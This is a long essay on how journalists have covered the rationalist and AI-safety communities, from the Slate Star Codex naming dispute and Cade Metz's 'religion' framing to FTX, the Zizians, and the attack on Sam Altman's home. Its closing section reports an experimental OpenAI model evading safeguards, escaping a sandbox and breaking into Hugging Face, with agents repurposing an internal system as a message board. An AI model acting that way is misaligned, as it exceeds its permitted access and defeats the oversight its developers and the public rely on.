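By the time Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky appeared in September 2025, the New York Times and the rationalists had been quarreling for more than five years. They first fell out over whether the paper should print a blogger's surname, and later over whether fear of AI is a kind of religion. Cade Metz was the reporter both times. He covers AI for the Times and wrote *Genius Makers*, a book about Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers of deep learning.

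### The deleted blog

In June 2020 Metz was working on an article about Slate Star Codex, the blog of Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had vouched for Chivers. Alexander wrote under his first and middle names, leaving out his surname. According to Alexander, Metz told him that the article would be mostly positive and would mention the blog's early coverage of the coronavirus, but that Times policy required it to include his full name.

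Alexander objected for several reasons. Psychiatrists try to keep their private lives out of treatment, and he thought patients who read his daily opinions would struggle to see him as only their doctor. He also thought his clinic might fire him. One of his commenters said that someone had sent armed police to their home on a false report, and Alexander worried about the same thing happening at his home, where he lived with ten other people, including a baby. On 22 June he took down all 1,557 posts and left a note saying that without a blog there would be no story.

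The note asked readers to complain politely to the paper's technology editor, and suggested that important people in tech mention their status. Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) argued in *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media*, published in The New Yorker that July, that Alexander must have known people would take this as incitement. Alexander had not named Metz, but the investor Balaji Srinivasan did so on Twitter about three hours later. Angry messages poured in, and Metz later wrote that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number.

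Within days, more than 6,000 people had signed a petition asking the Times not to print the name. They included Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer and Sam Altman.

Lewis-Kraus, who had recently written for the Times's magazine, thought the rationalists' theories about the paper's motives were ludicrous, including one that it wanted to punish Alexander for a post about disliking paywalls. He admired much of Alexander's writing. But he said the rationalists had sheltered "some genuinely egregious ideas", and that Alexander might have deleted the blog because he feared a reporter would find good reasons to criticize it. Many rationalists accepted this as fair, but Metz later said he didn't think the article was fair to him.

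In January 2021 Alexander started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and published his full name, Scott Siskind. In *Still Alive*, his first post there, he described the consequences of the protest. He had quit his job to protect his employer, lost a five-digit sum in income, and watched trolls post his surname everywhere. He also wrote that the Times had probably wanted to run a fairly boring article and had a rule about names.

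Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021), came out the next month. It called the blog "a window into the psyche of many tech leaders" and reported that white supremacists and neo-fascists had been among the voices there. Alexander now thought the *Times* was retaliating against him for embarrassing it.

The evidence for revenge is thin. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the affair, describes the article as misleading but calls talk of a hit job "silly and conspiratorial". It argues that every reporter needs a frame to turn a mass of facts into a story, and that the Times chooses its frames unusually early. A former editor recalled that the paper sometimes asked reporters to plan the narrative for their subject a year ahead and then find stories to match. The journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, called the article terrible but also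 called Alexander's explanation too conspiratorial.

Another, simpler explanation is that when a man deletes 1,557 posts because the paper plans to print his name, a reporter will want to know what is in them.

### Was it right to name him?

Metz explained his decision in March 2024 to Zack Davis, a longtime member of the rationalist community who often criticizes it. In Davis's transcript, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz says that Alexander was influential and that finding his surname took less than five minutes. He says the Times leaves out facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone, and that it could not do its job of telling people the truth if it started holding back obvious facts. This is a serious principle, because powerful people often want newspapers to leave something out.

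The Times had not always followed its policy of using real names. Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* made this complaint within days of the blog's deletion, and Lewis-Kraus notes that Alexander's supporters soon found other people whose pseudonyms the paper had respected, including Banksy and a member of ISIS. Lewis-Kraus thought the paper was applying a flexible policy clumsily, not pursuing a secret agenda.

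The five-minute search is also the wrong test. Metz used the blog to find the surname, but Alexander was worried that people who knew his surname would find the blog. As a commenter on the transcript pointed out, a patient who knew only their psychiatrist's full name would probably have needed longer to do that. An article in the Times would have made it easy. Metz did not argue that patients have an interest in knowing what their psychiatrist writes in public, though one could. When Davis asked what public interest the surname served, Metz mainly explained why Alexander was worth writing about. I agree that he was, but a newspaper could have reported that a blogger was early to recommend masks and left out his surname.

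Alexander had published his real name himself before the article appeared, so the Times did not expose it. The damage came from the newspaper's plan to name him and from his response.

### The sentences about Charles Murray

The article's most disputed passage says that in one post Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray", the political scientist who "proposed a link between race and I.Q." in *The Bell Curve*. It then says that in another post Alexander pointed out Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

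The two sentences in the Times about Alexander and Murray are accurate, but neither is evidence that Alexander shares Murray's view of race, as most readers would conclude. In his reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander quotes the paragraph in which he sided with Murray, and it is about poverty. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver from Kentucky could learn to code, and both favored a guaranteed basic income. The other post the Times mentioned only reported what Murray thinks about race.

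Metz told Davis that what he wrote was true and that people could interpret it in different ways. He also said that Alexander and his readers often discussed these subjects, and that much of the reporting behind the article went unpublished. The best version of this defense is that the article indirectly gave readers a roughly accurate picture.

Some evidence supports it. According to Lewis-Kraus, Alexander placed himself in 2017 on the "hereditarian left", whose members think that genes matter a great deal in human affairs but that society should act as though they don't. The Kentucky paragraph is also slightly closer to *The Bell Curve* than Alexander's summary suggests. In that paragraph, he writes that neither he nor Murray would reduce *all* class differences to heredity, which implies that both would attribute some of them to it.

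But someone can think genes explain a lot about individuals without thinking that one race is genetically less intelligent than another. Metz should not have hinted that Alexander believed the second claim without printing evidence that he did.

The article also reported that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He made the comparison in 2014 about a specific group he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017, before the Times used the passage, he had crossed it out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context.

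### Was the blog important enough to investigate?

Metz has the better case here. The petition defending the blog is good evidence of the blog's influence, since the head of OpenAI signed it and few psychiatrists could get that support. Metz also told Davis that OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk mentions Slate Star Codex. Newcomer, a newsletter about the tech industry, argued that there would be more "proxy wars" like this one until the public knew where investors like Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel stood on liberal democracy.

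The Scholar's Stage says the article greatly exaggerated the rationalists' influence, and suggests that the blog it covered may have reached only a handful of tech billionaires and a few dozen academics. But reaching even a handful of billionaires gives a blog a lot of influence, which is a good reason for a reporter to read it closely.

The effects of that influence are harder to identify. The New York Times quoted a computer scientist who worried that the blog "gives voice to fringe groups". In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) said the article's thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He cheerfully agreed, reasoning that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things.

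Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, says she suggested that Metz test the gateway claim against evidence. He could look at the blog's annual reader survey, compare it with surveys of other groups, or examine traffic to right-wing sites. The article instead said she thought that "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair", and that Metz needed to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Metz says he checked the passage with her before publication and that she objected only afterward. Even if she approved it, the article made a sensible suggestion sound absurd.

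The economist Noah Smith complained in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that the article fed a mistaken stereotype of Silicon Valley as full of right-wingers. The later reader survey that Han cites supports Smith as far as the blog's readers are concerned, since most respondents called themselves liberals or social democrats. But it doesn't show how many readers moved to the right after they started reading, so it doesn't settle the gateway claim.

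### A temple in Berkeley

Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (August 2025) is about Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists hold conferences and newcomers train in AI safety research. The organization that runs LessWrong bought the hotel through a company for $16.5 million.

Metz calls the place a temple in his first sentence. He notes the stained glass in a building called Bayes House, after the mathematician Thomas Bayes, and compares a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's Sequences to Bible study. Each December, hundreds gather elsewhere in the area for a solstice celebration with songs about technology and talk about the fate of the world. At the latest one, Ozy Brennan, the critic of the TESCREAL label, told the crowd that if humanity failed, "100 percent of the children will die". A Franciscan sister who teaches theology told Metz that religion is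 "text and story and ritual", and that the rationalists have all three. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, asked how much more "cult-y" the group would have to be to count as a cult.

Metz didn't invent the comparison to religion. In an extract published by Mosaic (2023), the writer Tara Isabella Burton describes a rationalist solstice she attended in New York in 2018 as a Hanukkah without God, complete with battery-operated candles. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein quotes an atheist rabbi who taught him and liked to say that there was no God, but "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future." Rationalists make the comparison too. At 17, Davis wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible.

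So the religion frame fits much of what Metz saw. But his readers learn what the rationalists sing without learning why they think AI could kill anyone. He describes their money and their links to the board members who briefly removed Altman from OpenAI, and never sets out the reasoning. He also calls Roko's basilisk "a Rationalist belief", although it is unclear whether many rationalists ever believed it. (The article covers Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud but leaves out the Zizians, a violent offshoot of the community.)

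The newsletter The Nerd Reich took the comparison much further. *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* quoted Metz's article at length, then brought up Jim Jones and the Manson Family. Metz had written nothing like that, but the idea of a temple easily leads to the idea of a cult, and one of his sources had already suggested a cult.

### Faith or an uncertain argument?

Davis interviewed Metz again eight days after the article appeared. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, Davis asked about the phrase "near-religious concerns about A.I." and suggested that "concerns about A.I." would have been just as informative.

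Metz replied that he writes for laypeople, who may hear that AI could destroy humanity and take it at face value, as if ChatGPT were about to jump out at them. He said they need to know that nobody can say how today's technology would become capable of that, and he called the argument "a leap of faith". In an audio commentary on the article, he had earlier said that there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain, and that the case for it was "an argument based on faith".

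Davis agreed that nobody knew how to get there, but he objected that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. As one piece of evidence, he cited METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long the same tasks take people. That length had been doubling about every seven months. Anyone who thinks this trend is a poor guide to the future has to explain why, as they would with any other measurement.

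Metz did explain why, saying that the same group had found that AI tools slowed programmers down and that trends sometimes stop. Davis told him it would have been great if he had said that in the article. Davis seems right, because readers can weigh a criticism of the evidence, but if a reporter tells them that an argument rests on faith, they will assume there is no evidence.

Metz also said that these trends were logarithmic, not exponential, and Davis called this an important point, but it is wrong about METR's trend. If models can do one-hour tasks today, the trend implies that they would manage two-hour tasks in seven months, four-hour tasks in 14 and eight-hour tasks in 21. This repeated doubling is exponential growth. It looks like a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale, which may have caused the confusion.

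A commenter on the transcript read "near-religious" more kindly, since many Times readers are religious themselves and wouldn't take the word as an insult. They might understand it to mean that the concern is about the end of the world, makes heavy moral demands and holds a community together. All of this is true of many rationalists, and it is a reasonable defense of the phrase. But it doesn't defend "an argument based on faith", which describes the argument and not the people who make it.

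Metz's strongest point is that people were confidently telling the public that human-level AI would arrive in a year or two, but could not explain how it would happen. A trend on test tasks can't show whether some essential discovery is still missing, so anyone who is certain about the date has gone beyond the evidence, and readers deserve to know that.

Davis answers that skeptics have the same problem, since "It won't happen soon" is also a forecast that nobody can prove. A reporter who describes only one side's forecast as faith tells readers which side to believe while appearing to describe a debate.

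Davis then brought up Hinton. Metz had been the first to report Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton has said that his independent impression is that the existential threat is above 50%, and Davis remarked that he obviously didn't get that from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Metz answered that he had pushed back on much of what Hinton said, and that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. He said that very smart and experienced people who work on the same technology "completely disagree", but that a community has also driven much of what is happening, and people need to know about it.

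All of that is true, but it doesn't support the word "faith". Experts disagreeing is what one would expect if the argument is uncertain, and it should leave readers unsure who is right. Hinton isn't a perfect counterexample, because he had talked with Bostrom by 2015 and so had already encountered the movement's ideas. But people can hear an argument from someone in a movement and accept it because they think it is sound.

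### Metz's book: influence or argument?

Metz has been working on a book about the rationalists and their effect on the AI companies. On 20 August 2025, Davis sent him an email of about 2,000 words, hoping to influence the book. Davis asked why it was about Yudkowsky and not Ray Kurzweil, whose promises of immortality and superintelligence fit the comparison to religion much better. He answered that Yudkowsky's essays about reasoning were credible to people who already knew science and technology. If Davis is right, a book that leaves out the reasoning can't explain Yudkowsky's influence.

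This is a good argument because it starts from Metz's own question. It doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, since bad arguments can persuade people with technical training too. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, suggested a less flattering explanation to Metz, which was that people get attention for apocalyptic warnings sooner than they get credit for correct predictions.

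Metz replied that Davis had explained his position well and that other people's positions were worth representing too. On 2 October he and Davis met Vassar and Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, for a conversation that Davis recorded.

Metz wanted to know about 2008, when Yudkowsky was publishing essays about how to think clearly. When his readers met in person, they talked about whether AI would kill them. Metz pointed to an older message in which Yudkowsky said that he lacked the people he needed to build a safe AI, and that every movement needs a book. Metz thought Yudkowsky might be spreading his own beliefs under the name of rational thinking. Taylor agreed that Yudkowsky had a strategy, but said that he tried to teach people to reason first because they kept making basic errors when he argued with them about AI. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone who sincerely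 believes that clear thinkers will agree with him can teach and recruit at the same time.

Metz also said that a brick could fall on his head and kill him when he left home, and asked how likely AI was to kill him that same day. Taylor offered a rough calculation. If a superintelligence will arrive at a random time in the next 100 years, the chance that it arrives on any given day is about one in 36,500. Multiplying that by the chance that it kills people gives, on Taylor's estimate, a far higher risk than the brick. Metz objected that bricks exist, while this AI may not. Davis replied that a brick about to fall on Metz was hypothetical too.

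Davis was right that people can give a probability to something that may not exist. But Taylor's figure assumes that every day of the century is equally likely, which she admitted was not exactly right. For AI to kill Metz that day, someone would need to have built a superintelligence in secret, which Davis himself thought very unlikely. So Metz had good reason to be calm about the next 24 hours, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the next 20 years.

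Davis told Metz he feared the book would say "here are these weird people forming a doomsday cult". He added that this part was true, but that the danger was also real. Metz then asked him why it had become a doomsday cult, which was a natural question but also what Davis had been afraid of.

Metz said that many rationalists refuse to speak to him, and called this "cult-like behavior". A more ordinary explanation is that people avoid reporters they think have treated their friends unfairly. But a reporter who can't interview insiders will rely more on chaplains and theologians. Davis also asked why the Times had given its profile of Yudkowsky to Roose when Metz had told him in September that he was writing one. He suspected that Yudkowsky had been unwilling to talk to Metz. Metz declined to comment.

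"The book is different," Metz said when Davis complained about his articles. No publisher appears to have announced a title or date for it since. Metz has kept the religious theme in his newspaper work, writing in May 2026 about how people building AI in San Francisco were dismissing Pope Leo's warnings. One founder told him about a generation of scientists who had shunned traditional religion in favor of technology, according to an extract on New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026). Metz applied the religious comparison in that article to people who are eager to build AI. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Émile Torres applies it to doomers as well, describing them and accelerationists as members of one futuristic faith who disagree about how the world will end.

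### What has happened to AI since

AI has kept improving quickly since August 2025, though Metz was right that trends sometimes stop. The wave of AI results in mathematics and the jump in the success rate of OpenAI's research agents both came after the interview. The statement that there was "no hard evidence" for human-level AI was already hard to defend, and it is much harder to defend now. The finding about slower programmers came from tests of early 2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

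Metz's claim that nobody knows how to get there has held up better. The models in Epoch AI's test fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training method, so researchers can't yet rely on AI to find the way by itself. Progress in mathematics also doesn't show whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone, or whether people could stop it.

He was right to doubt the shortest forecasts too. In late 2026 the best models still failed some questions that people find easy, so anyone who promised in August 2025 that AI would fully match the human brain within a year was wrong. Davis had not promised that. When Metz asked him about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress and possible extinction that Scott Alexander helped write, Davis said, "I expect to be alive in 2027." He worried that people would stop listening if such warnings came too early, when the danger could still be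 real five or ten years later.

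## How have reporters linked scandal and violence to the movement's ideas?

In his article about Lighthaven, Cade Metz covered Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud alongside the stained glass and the solstice songs. Other reporters have treated crimes and scandals as evidence of where the movement's ideas lead. They have done this most often with the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company in 2022, accounts of sexual misconduct and psychological harm published in 2023, a breakaway group linked to six deaths, and an attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026.

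Suppose a church treasurer steals from the collection. He might have done it because the church taught him to. The church might have made it easy by trusting a fellow believer and never checking the books. Or the theft might have nothing to do with the church. Each explanation needs different evidence. To show that an idea caused an act, a reporter needs evidence that the act follows from the idea, and that the person believed the idea beforehand and didn't just use it as an excuse. To blame the way a community works, a reporter has to find out who knew, who depended on whom and what happened to complaints. To rule out coincidence, someone has to compare the community with similar people elsewhere, which almost nobody has done.

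### FTX and effective altruism

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. About $8 billion was missing. A year later, a jury convicted FTX's founder, Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and he appealed.

Reporters who linked Bankman-Fried to effective altruism were describing a real connection. When he was a student, William MacAskill talked to him about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. By 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation had promised more than $100 million, some of it for AI safety, and MacAskill was advising it. The journalist Max Read wrote in his newsletter in 2025 that effective altruism "famously lay behind" Bankman-Fried's desire to amass wealth. That is a fair account of why he went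 into finance, but it doesn't explain why he took his customers' money, which hardly anyone else who earns to give has done.

The best evidence on whether Sam Bankman-Fried's ideas contributed to his fraud came out at his trial. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm and had pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall. She said he didn't think utilitarianism could justify rules against lying and stealing.

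Months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was broadly willing to play, and to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 1.02, so someone who cares only about the expected total should never stop. After ten rounds the expected total is about 1.22 worlds, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Someone willing to accept those odds might well take large risks with other people's deposits.

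Bankman-Fried, however, supplied evidence that the ideas were a disguise rather than a motive. Days after the collapse, Kelsey Piper of Vox, which had received a grant from his family's foundation, asked him whether the ethics talk was mostly a front. He more or less agreed, though he later said he had meant the things companies do to look good. Both he and Ellison had a personal stake in their accounts, since Ellison hoped for a lighter sentence and Bankman-Fried was facing prosecution.

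Before the scandal, MacAskill had warned in print against doing harm on the basis of a calculation that the results will be good. So the fraud went against what the movement's leaders taught, but it fits a cruder version of the same reasoning that one very rich follower may have believed.

The case against the movement's leaders is easier to make because it doesn't depend on what Bankman-Fried was thinking. In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that colleagues who left his trading firm in 2018 had warned prominent effective altruists, including MacAskill, that he was untrustworthy. The movement kept accepting his money and benefiting from his fame. Alter also reported that none of these colleagues had foreseen fraud on such a scale. Professional investors, who had more access to his accounts and more reason to read them, trusted him too, so people who worry about the far future were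 not the only ones who were too trusting of FTX.

### Misconduct and breakdowns

A month before that story, Alter published another about sexual misconduct in effective altruism. Seven women described experiences ranging from harassment to assault. They and others told her about a mostly male world in which the same people might control someone's job prospects, share a house with them and want to date them. In March 2023 Ellen Huet published a feature in Bloomberg about the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism. In a passage that Read quotes, five women accuse men in the community of misconduct. Some of the women stayed anonymous because they feared retribution.

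Huet blamed ideas more directly than Alter did. Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* quotes her view that the movement "valorizes extremes", such as giving the most money or doing the utmost good. She thought this could provide cover for bad behavior.

Ozy Brennan's essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk magazine in August 2025, describes a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, curing him would be worth almost any amount of their time, money and emotional energy. He also wanted sex. (Brennan calls him an alleged rapist and mentions no criminal case.) The reasoning is valid but rests on an absurd premise. Consequentialism, the view that only results matter, gave his followers a reason to put up with exploitation,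 though it didn't make him exploit anyone.

Most of what Alter reported can be explained without the movement's ideas. One woman said that an influential man arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, had her stay at his home and made a sexual remark to her there. A board member of one of effective altruism's main charities later identified himself as the man, apologized and resigned. A member of the team that handles complaints had known about the incident since 2021. The arrangement was wrong whatever the man believed about the future of humanity, and a woman looking for work might hesitate to complain about him.

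The team replied that it had already acted on several of the cases in the article, for instance by barring people from events. Other members of the community asked whether misconduct was any more common among them than elsewhere. Neither article can answer that reasonable question, because looking for victims doesn't show a reporter how common misconduct is. But even a low rate would not excuse a system in which people with power over others' careers also host them and pursue them romantically.

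The reports of psychological harm are more closely tied to beliefs about AI. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who later talked to Metz, wrote in 2021 about psychotic breaks among people around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. Read quotes her as saying that she and others grew distant from relatives and old friends, who did not grasp how important their work was. Scott Alexander replied that the trouble came mainly from a circle around Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI, and Taylor disputed his account.

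Even if Alexander was right about the circle, the belief could still have caused some of the harm. Someone who thinks that everyone may die, and that their own work might prevent it, has a reason to neglect sleep and friends that people in most jobs don't have. That doesn't make the belief false, since doctors also burn out during real epidemics.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group, many of them transgender and vegan, who gathered around the blogger Ziz LaSota after she fell out with the rationalists. They are linked to six deaths. In November 2022 a tenant allegedly stabbed Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, with a samurai sword while he was trying to evict members of the group. Lind survived, and shot and killed another tenant, Emma Borhanian. On 31 December someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone stabbed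 Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, stopped a car in Vermont, and he and a passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shootout.

The cases are still before the courts. In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (paNOW, 2026) reports that the authorities don't believe she acted alone. The district attorney acknowledged that there was no "smoking gun" (Barmann, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, 2026).

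Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car in Vermont, is accused of killing Maland and could face the death penalty if convicted. In July, Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reported that Youngblut's lawyers had questioned the accuracy of law enforcement's account of the shooting. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, later reported that September's hearing was the first in more than a year, and that the judge was unhappy with how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence. LaSota, the group's alleged leader, was preparing in November to represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland that does not concern any of the deaths, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

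Two of the six dead were members of the group, and Lind shot one of them after someone had put a sword through him. Read nevertheless introduces the Zizians as a cult "implicated in at least six murders". (He also gets Lind's first name wrong.)

Journalists tried several explanations for the Vermont shooting within weeks. The New York Post first reported a "migrant suspect", but Youngblut is American and Bauckholt was a German with a valid visa. Right-wing outlets then emphasized that members of the group were transgender. Journalists then turned to rationalism as an explanation.

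In *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, a feature for The Nation, Byron (2025) objects strongly to the second explanation. She argues that the group's ideology shifted but always included the fear that AI could annihilate humanity, and that LaSota's followers thought only they could save the world from Roko's basilisk. She also blames trauma, isolation and young transgender people having nowhere else to turn. Byron is right that one can't infer a motive for murder from several suspects being transgender, but one can't infer it from their fear of AI either, since she herself says plenty of people in Silicon Valley share that fear.

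Her headline calls the group a "trans cult", but near the end of the article she writes that they are "not a trans cult, not really". She also states as fact that Maximilian Snyder stabbed Lind to death, although he was then awaiting trial.

Read puts less weight on AI and more on habits of mind. He says that rationalism doesn't necessarily lead people into violence. He argues that LessWrong appeals to people who want to improve themselves, will change their minds when they meet a good argument, and aren't afraid of weird conclusions. These are virtues, but together they can produce someone who is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". A person willing to say "that sounds nuts" and leave the room has some protection against cults, even if they can't find the flaw in the argument.

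This explains well why some people might be easy to recruit. It explains much less about why a group would turn violent, since most cults don't kill anyone. Headlines have tended to leave out this difference. Ingram takes the causal claim for granted in his title, *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?* New Humanist's *Several killings have been linked to a movement that calls itself “rationalist”* connects the deaths to the whole movement in its headline, but to "one small spinoff" in the text.

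### Which idea?

Fear of AI is a poor explanation for the choice of victims, who were a landlord, a retirement-age couple and a Border Patrol agent. None of them was developing advanced AI. The case of Lind, the landlord, also suggests ordinary motives, because he wanted his tenants out and was about to testify against some of them.

A piece of decision theory is a better candidate for the link between the movement's ideas and the violence. *The Zizians*, an archived page warning people not to join the group, traces the group's conduct to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed for puzzles like Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted your choice. The writer Ian Leslie describes LaSota as obsessed with a rationalist theory that one should never back down from a confrontation. The reasoning is that people have no reason to threaten you if they can predict you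 will never give in.

Suppose extortionists can each do you £1,000 of damage and demand £100 to leave you alone. If they know you pay, they will all try it, and each will cost you £100. If they know you refuse, most won't bother, but some will carry out the threat anyway, out of spite or because they never heard about your policy. If one in 20 does, refusing costs an average of £50 per extortionist, which is better than paying. If one in five does, it costs £200, which is worse.

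The theory favors standing firm only when enough people are predicting what you will do and adjusting to it. A Border Patrol agent making a traffic stop doesn't know how the people he stops have resolved to act, and he isn't trying to extort them. The rule that one should always escalate distorts the theory, and the warning page calls LaSota's ideas about decision theory "nonsense".

Brennan nonetheless blames this rule, in stronger terms than Byron or Read uses for any idea. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people connected with various troubled groups, including exes and the father of a child's best friend. These personal ties got people to talk, but would disqualify a reporter at most newspapers. Despite being an insider, Brennan faults the community's ideas rather than a few manipulative leaders, and says that the Zizians attacked their landlord and fought the police because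 they believed their version of decision theory.

There are two reasons to take this seriously. Members had argued for the rule for years before anyone was hurt, so they didn't invent it afterward as an excuse. And Snyder, who allegedly killed Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which makes it hard to say that she controlled him through threats or sleep deprivation. But Brennan's confident sentence about motives comes immediately after an admission that anything written about the group's inner workings is speculative, because there are no former members to interview. If Snyder is convicted, his trial may show what he believed, but many other people read the same blog without stabbing anyone.

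Brennan's evidence on another group, Leverage Research, is better because it allows a comparison between teams that shared an employer and many of the same ideas. Some staff at this research organization came to believe in demons and fought each other with occult rituals. The teams with practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while the ones that spent ten hours at a stretch examining each other's minds did not. This suggests that the ideas alone weren't enough to cause such behavior. Staff also relied on Leverage for housing, friends and even therapy, and teams kept their work secret from each other, so the saner ones couldn't act as a check.

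The Zizians were isolated too, but by then the community was trying to keep them out. The Center for Applied Rationality had barred LaSota from a reunion in 2019, and when she and others blockaded the reunion in masks, rationalists put up a website warning people about them. The community may have contributed to their isolation earlier. According to Read, someone senior at the Center told LaSota that she was probably "net negative" for efforts to make AI safe, which is a terrible thing to tell someone who thinks nothing else matters. Brennan recommends that rationalists stop treating people's lives as pointless if they can't get a job in AI safety.

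Coincidence is harder to rule out than most of the coverage implies. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists aren't more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", because a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention. If there are 10,000 rationalists (a guess) and they kill at about the American average of six per 100,000 people a year, they would be expected to commit slightly more than one killing in two years. They may turn out to be responsible for four in that time, but all four involve a single circle of acquaintances, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

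### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors say he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, had written about his opposition to AI companies, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was being treated. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police had also looked for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout,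 and who they thought might be a co-conspirator.

The Spectator used the attack to argue that predictions of doom are themselves dangerous. Its writer says that the Zizians seem to have reasoned from "machines may kill us all" to "therefore we may kill", that "the Altman firebomber" also appeared to think doom was near, and that "Apocalyptic logic licenses apocalyptic behavior." The article treats a defendant as guilty, and its account of the Zizians' reasoning doesn't fit their alleged victims. The writer also blames a kind of leftism whose adherents want to punish the rich. That motive would explain an attack on a billionaire's house even if fear of AI played no part.

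Still, if the prosecutors are right about what Moreno-Gama wrote and carried, his case is much more closely linked to AI than the Zizians' is. The target was the head of an AI company, and the suspect's writings gave a reason for choosing him. If the defense is right about psychosis, illness might explain why he became violent, but what he had been reading could still explain whose house he went to.

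The general argument about incitement is weaker. To get from "AI may kill everyone" to "I should attack this man", a person also has to believe that the attack would make extinction less likely. It almost certainly wouldn't, because OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, its rivals would carry on, and politicians would become less willing to listen to anyone who shared the attacker's fears. Most people would also say that murder is wrong whatever it achieves. Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things people shouldn't do even when they have a really good argument for doing them, and gives murder as the example.

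Very few of the people who fear AI seem to turn to violence. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. If even one in a thousand of them had decided to attack someone, there would have been about 30 attacks. Altman himself signed that year's statement about the risk of extinction, so if such warnings count as incitement, he took part in it.

A warning that reaches millions of people will reach some who are mentally ill or looking for a cause, and a single attacker can kill someone. Advocates therefore have good reason to say plainly that violence is wrong and would not work. This is harder for Yudkowsky than for most advocates, because he wants governments to be ready to bomb data centers that break an international ban. Reporters who quote him on air strikes should make clear that he means governments enforcing a treaty, which is very different from someone throwing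 a bottle of petrol over a fence.

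## How did the press handle an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026?

Most of the people in the earlier stories were outside the AI companies or on their fringes, but Jacob Coxon had been training the companies' models. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days and set off what was probably the largest wave of coverage of extinction risk from AI so far.

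### The break-in at Hugging Face

Reporters had been writing about misbehaving AI since July, when OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *Autonomous Agents*, a Columbia Journalism Review feature on tech podcasts, describes this as the first alarm about AI for many Americans. State and federal lawmakers from both parties called for investigations and legal action. Outlets differed on how many models took part. *Autonomous Agents* mentions one, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions two that reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software.

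Podcasters inside the industry took the news more calmly. Jordi Hays of TBPN, a show that OpenAI had bought that spring, said that where there is fear there is also "an opportunity for commercial solutions". Dwarkesh Patel was most interested in how the AI agents had turned an internal system into a message board. He compared this to Philip II of Macedon assembling his army. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since Philip's son used that army to conquer Persia.

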